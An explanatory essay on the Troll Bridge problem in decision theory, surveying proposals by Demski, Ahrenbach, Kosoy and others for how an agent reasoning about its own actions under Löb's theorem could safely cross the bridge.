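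1. For 8.50, the agent can buy a ticket that pays 10 if the bridge holds, with a full refund if the agent stays. Conditional on crossing, the ticket is worth 9, so the agent buys it.
2. In a side bet, the agent receives 1.60 if it crosses and pays 1.40 if it stays. At even odds this is worth +0.10, so the agent accepts.
3. When the agent chooses its action, the bookie offers to buy the ticket back for 5.50 if it crosses. The agent now judges by its counterfactuals, which make the ticket worth 5, so it prefers crossing and selling to crossing and keeping the ticket.

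If the agent crosses, its bets total −8.50 + 5.50 + 1.60 = −1.40. If it stays, it gets its refund and loses 1.40 overall. The loss is the same either way, so the bets also leave the agent as undecided as before.

The example works only if the agent considers each offer without anticipating later ones. An agent that foresaw the third offer would know that it was going to sell at a loss, and could refuse the ticket. Demski still finds his argument "fairly damning", and reports that Eisenstat, who had favoured something like the permissive theory, came to agree with it.

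### A belief that experience may not correct

Demski's other complaint is that a permissive agent may never learn from its mistakes. He uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the small box holds 1 and the big box holds 10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the big box. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. Two traders in a logical inductor's market bet on what each action would yield:

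| | Taking one box | Taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Physical view: the contents are already fixed | 10p | 1 + 10p |
| Logical view: the prediction matches the choice | 10 | 1 |

Suppose p is one half and the physical view sets the prices, at 5 for one box and 6 for both. The agent takes one box and gets 10, as the logical view predicted. Once this choice is known, p becomes 1. On the physical view, one box then yields 10 and both would have yielded 11, so the prices rise to those values. A logical trader who bought a share in the first counterfactual and sold one in the second gains 5 and loses 5, and so makes no profit from the correct prediction. If the agent had taken both boxes, the prices would have fallen to 0 and 1, and the trader would again have broken even.

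With ordinary conditional bets, the market would have cancelled the bet on the action not taken, and the trader would have kept the 5. A basic counterfactual stays on the market forever, although nothing can settle it. Demski found no strategy that defeats the physical view, but he did not prove that the view can survive in this way. A reader suggested that the price of the untaken option might not change, which would let the logical trader win. Demski replied that this would be good news, but he did not see what would keep the price fixed.

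### Agreement in fact, but not in every hypothesis

Demski's proposal lies between the permissive theory and EDT. He wants constraints strong enough to make an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations converge as it learns, at least where it gets good feedback, but not so strong that the two must always be equal. In particular, the constraints must not let a proof of X determine the counterfactual value of crossing. He calls the proposal restrictive counterfactual decision theory.

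His example is an agent whose counterfactual expectations are +10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and whose conditional expectations happen to be the same. A bookie has no difference to exploit. Now assume that PA proves X. Under that assumption, the conditional expectation for crossing drops to −10, but the counterfactual one stays at +10. The agent acts on the counterfactual one, crosses, and gets +10. So a proof of X would not make X true, and the Löbian argument fails. Without that argument the proof never appears, the conditional expectation never drops, and the two numbers agree in fact. (If the troll tests PA and the agent gives probability q to PA's being inconsistent, both numbers should be 10 − 20q.)

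One reader objected that under the assumption, the agent acts on a counterfactual that its own logic has refuted, and asked how anyone could trust such an agent elsewhere. Demski answered that this is the sacrifice he is making, because any agent whose expectations fully follow its proofs will fail at the bridge. He would call the counterfactual wrong in logic but not in reality. An agent that had safely crossed many such bridges would have good evidence for it.

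The same approach also permits an agent that starts out believing that crossing would give −10, and so stays away and never tests the belief. Demski accepts that the wrong starting beliefs can bring the failure back, and says he is only making the definition of a rational agent broad enough to permit crossing. Another reader asked why a good learner should avoid the Löbian conclusion when nobody can point to the faulty inference. Demski suggests that the fault lies in inferring "crossing has no chance of giving +10" from "the agent does not both cross and get +10". Logic supports only the second statement, which is true of any agent that does not cross.

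#### Bets that a proof does not settle

Demski has not built the theory. He wrote that he had not concretely constructed any solution, and that he still lacked the further axioms, a proof that such an agent learns, and an analysis of how it behaves on other decision problems. A reader later outlined his own theory. He said an agent using it would cross the bridge and take one box in suitable versions of Newcomb's problem, but he had not fully formalised the theory, and it did not cover learning.

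Demski's most specific idea is a new kind of conditional bet. In the standard construction, a bet on A given B is a bet on "A and B" plus a hedge that returns the stake if B is false. Once PA proves X, the statement "the agent crosses and gets +10" is refuted, so its price goes to 0. The conditional probability of +10 then also goes to 0, so the agent does not cross.

Demski would replace the two bets with a single contract that traders cannot split. It pays 1 if the agent crosses and gets +10, pays nothing if the bridge explodes, and refunds the buyer if the agent stays. Suppose it trades at 0.98, which makes crossing worth 9.6. A trader who has seen a proof of X might sell the contract at that price. The trader then makes nothing if the agent stays, and loses 0.02 if the agent crosses and the bridge holds. The trader profits from the proof only if the bridge actually explodes, so the proof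 doesn't force the price down.

These contracts would probably still need a chicken rule, since a contract about an action that the agent never takes never pays out. Demski thinks the rule would do no harm here. An agent that crossed might have done so because the contract price favoured crossing, so one can no longer conclude that the chicken rule caused the crossing. The drawback is that this design gives up the usual definition of conditional probability, P(A|B) = P(A and B)/P(B), even where P(B) is above 0. Philosophers have questioned that formula mainly for conditions with probability 0. Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat suspected that somebody had already worked out such contracts for logical inductors, but could not quickly reconstruct them, and Demski conceded that the idea sounds like "a huge hack".

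### Treating proofs as less than conclusive

An agent can instead keep its conditional expectations and give proofs less than full weight. The market in *Passing Troll Bridge*, which caps each trader's bets, works this way. How much doubt such an agent needs depends on how likely it thinks it is to cross. X is false only if the agent crosses and gets +10, so:

P(+10, given crossing) = P(X is false) / P(crossing)

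With payoffs of +10 and −10, the agent crosses only if this is above one half. An agent that gives crossing a probability of 0.001 can cross only if it gives a probability of just over 0.0005 to X being false. For an agent that crosses such bridges regularly, and gives crossing a probability of 0.95, that figure must be above 0.475. Even if PA proved X, this agent would have to give X a probability below 0.525 to cross.

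Anyone could then buy shares in X for about half their guaranteed payout. Demski calls this looseness unprincipled, because the theory of belief gives no reason for it. He still finds the approach interesting and would welcome a better reason for the looseness. His own proposal could provide one, since it keeps the agent's beliefs strict and loosens only the link between those beliefs and the value of an action.

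### Thinking less

A reader of *Troll Bridge* said that he could cross the bridge while judging his actions as evidence. He would tell himself that he is generally reasonable and will probably be fine, and then stop thinking. Demski asked why the agent would stop, given that more thought usually helps. If its reason is the Löbian proof, he replied, stopping is too late because the agent has already found the proof. He said that an agent that reasons exactly as far as reasoning helps would have solved another open problem, which he calls logical updatelessness.

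The reader then suggested having the agent periodically consider a "stop thinking about this" action. He noticed that this might break the proof even if the agent never took that action. An agent that crossed might have done so because it had declined to follow a harmful line of thought, which is a sensible reason by its own standards. He could not rule out that a more complicated proof would replace the old one.

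Demski replied that ordinary EDT cannot stop partway through its reasoning, because it has to finish calculating its expectations before it can act. A logical inductor has an estimate at every stage, but the Löbian proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its estimates are still poor. An agent that wrongly took some line of thought to be harmful would also have no way of discovering its mistake.

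The reader's other idea was to let the agent undo a harmful thought by restoring its earlier beliefs and marking that line of reasoning as forbidden. Demski pointed out that an agent restored to exactly its earlier state would think the same thought again. If it is restored with a mark, it may use the mark to work out what it was not supposed to know. Even a perfect reset can fail. Suppose Omega rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent realises this at some point. An agent that realises it and then forgets no longer knows which action to take, and Omega punishes it anyway.

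### Choosing a policy early

The agent in Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* chooses a policy using market prices from an earlier day, without having to forget anything. A parameter sets how much earlier. If the agent goes back far enough, the choice comes before the Löbian proof. But according to Demski's sketch, the agent fails once the earlier prices reflect the proof. Because the proof is short, prices from before it may reflect very little about anything else.

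In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) meet the same difficulty with updateless agents, which take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what they now know. They observe that a logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything", so commitments based on them would be more or less arbitrary. They want an agent that uses what it has learned unless it has a good reason not to.

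They illustrate this with a biased coin. The agent sees some practice flips before Omega flips the coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for 10. On tails, Omega pays the agent 100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If Omega's prediction takes the practice flips as given, the agent should use them too, and pay if the chance of heads seems lower than 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips that the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. An updateless agent chooses correctly in both cases.

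At the bridge, the agent would have to ignore a proof as it ignores the practice flips in the second case. Demski and his co-authors do not yet know how to arrange this. A practice flip is a definite observation, whereas an agent that thinks for longer changes its beliefs without observing anything. They suggest treating the agent's whole state of belief as the observation, and describe Eisenstat's unpublished extension of logical induction, which would make this possible. It is still a conjecture that the result would support a good updateless agent.

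The theorems in *Understanding Trust* address a different question, namely when an agent has no incentive to rewrite itself. The simplest one assumes a fair world, where payoffs depend on what the agent does and not on how it chooses. The troll that tests PA is fair, since every program that crosses gets the same payoff. A troll that watches for exploration is unfair, because the payoff for crossing then depends on how the agent chose to cross.

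But an agent can see no reason to change its own design and still refuse to cross. Suppose the agent that weighs probabilities has a third option, rewriting itself as a program whose only line is "cross", with a chicken rule for that option too. Suppose also that the troll blows up the bridge if any chicken rule led the agent onto it, directly or through a rewrite. If PA proved that crossing and rewriting both lead to −10, only a chicken rule could make the agent do either, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So by Löb's theorem, PA does prove that both lead to −10, and the agent expects to gain nothing by becoming a program that would cross.

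### Beliefs without Löb's theorem

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) changes the agent's logic so that Löb's theorem is no longer derivable. He does not apply the result to Troll Bridge, but doing so would be straightforward. The usual derivation needs an agent that can form self-referential sentences, believes every theorem of its logic, and believes what follows from its beliefs. It also needs positive introspection, meaning that if the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach drops positive introspection and adds the axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction.

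The agent believes its axioms, so it believes that its own beliefs are consistent. If the troll strikes only when those beliefs are inconsistent, the agent is sure that crossing gives +10, so it crosses. If the agent had positive introspection, believing in its own consistency would make it inconsistent, by Löb's theorem.

The drawback is that the agent can believe something without noticing that it does. That may suit a model of human belief, but it doesn't fit an agent that acts on whatever PA proves, because PA proves □X whenever it proves X. An agent that accepts all of PA's theorems about itself also accepts the Löbian one.

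Ahrenbach's logic also has a problem that dropping introspection does not solve. It describes knowledge as well as belief, and it keeps the rule that the agent knows only truths. Let S be the sentence "the agent does not know S". If the agent knew S, then S would be true and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know S, which means S is true. This argument proves S, and the agent knows every theorem, so the agent also knows S, which is a contradiction. Ahrenbach insists that a realistic agent can form such sentences, so his account of knowledge needs another repair before an agent could reason with it, though the belief part alone would be enough at the bridge.

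### Infra-Bayesian agents

An infra-Bayesian agent works with a set of hypotheses, rather than one probability for each outcome, and picks the policy whose worst case over the set is best. Suppose its hypotheses give an explosion probabilities from 0 up to r. The worst-case expected payoff for crossing is 10 − 20r, so the agent crosses if r is below one half. If it stays, it does so out of caution that depends on its starting beliefs, which makes its choice different from the refusal in Troll Bridge.

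Demski wrote in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that a meaningful solution has to respect logic, that the infra-Bayesian approach does not, and that it was unclear how to make it do so. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the approach, asked him for a concrete scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail for this reason. Demski had none and was not predicting a failure. He saw no obvious way to pose an interesting version of the problem to such an agent, or to an ordinary reinforcement learner.

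Kosoy suggested studying the bridge with an infra-Bayesian form of modal logic, but did not know what the result would be. She also mentioned an extension called Turing reinforcement learning, in which the agent is uncertain about both the world and the results of computations, and the two uncertainties can depend on each other. Such an agent could at least represent a link between its crossing and the output of a proof search, which the troll's original trigger requires. Whether it would then find the Löbian proof conclusive is an open question.

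### Fitting the troll to each design

Demski changed the troll several times to keep earlier agents off the bridge, so a new troll might stop the new designs as well. One reader of *Troll Bridge* tried a troll that blows up the bridge when the agent crosses because of a counterfactual that does not match what happens. Suppose PA proves X, and the agent crosses because it expects +10. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent really gets −10, and a proof of X inside the assumption does not establish that. The reader accepted this correction. The trigger also leaves the payoff unsettled, because both outcomes are consistent with it. The agent's counterfactual is right if the bridge holds and wrong if it explodes.

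No design can safely cross if the troll instead blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses and PA proves X, the statement that crossing gives −10. Suppose that PA proves X and the agent crosses. Then the troll blows up the bridge, so U = −10. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's code, so any agent that crosses gets blown up, even a program whose only line is "cross".

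Demski's reply applies to this troll and to any other that strikes when an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. Such a troll punishes every agent that decides differently from EDT, and EDT does not cross, so no agent can cross safely. Staying is then the right answer, and the problem fails Demski's second test, which requires that the agent could have crossed safely.
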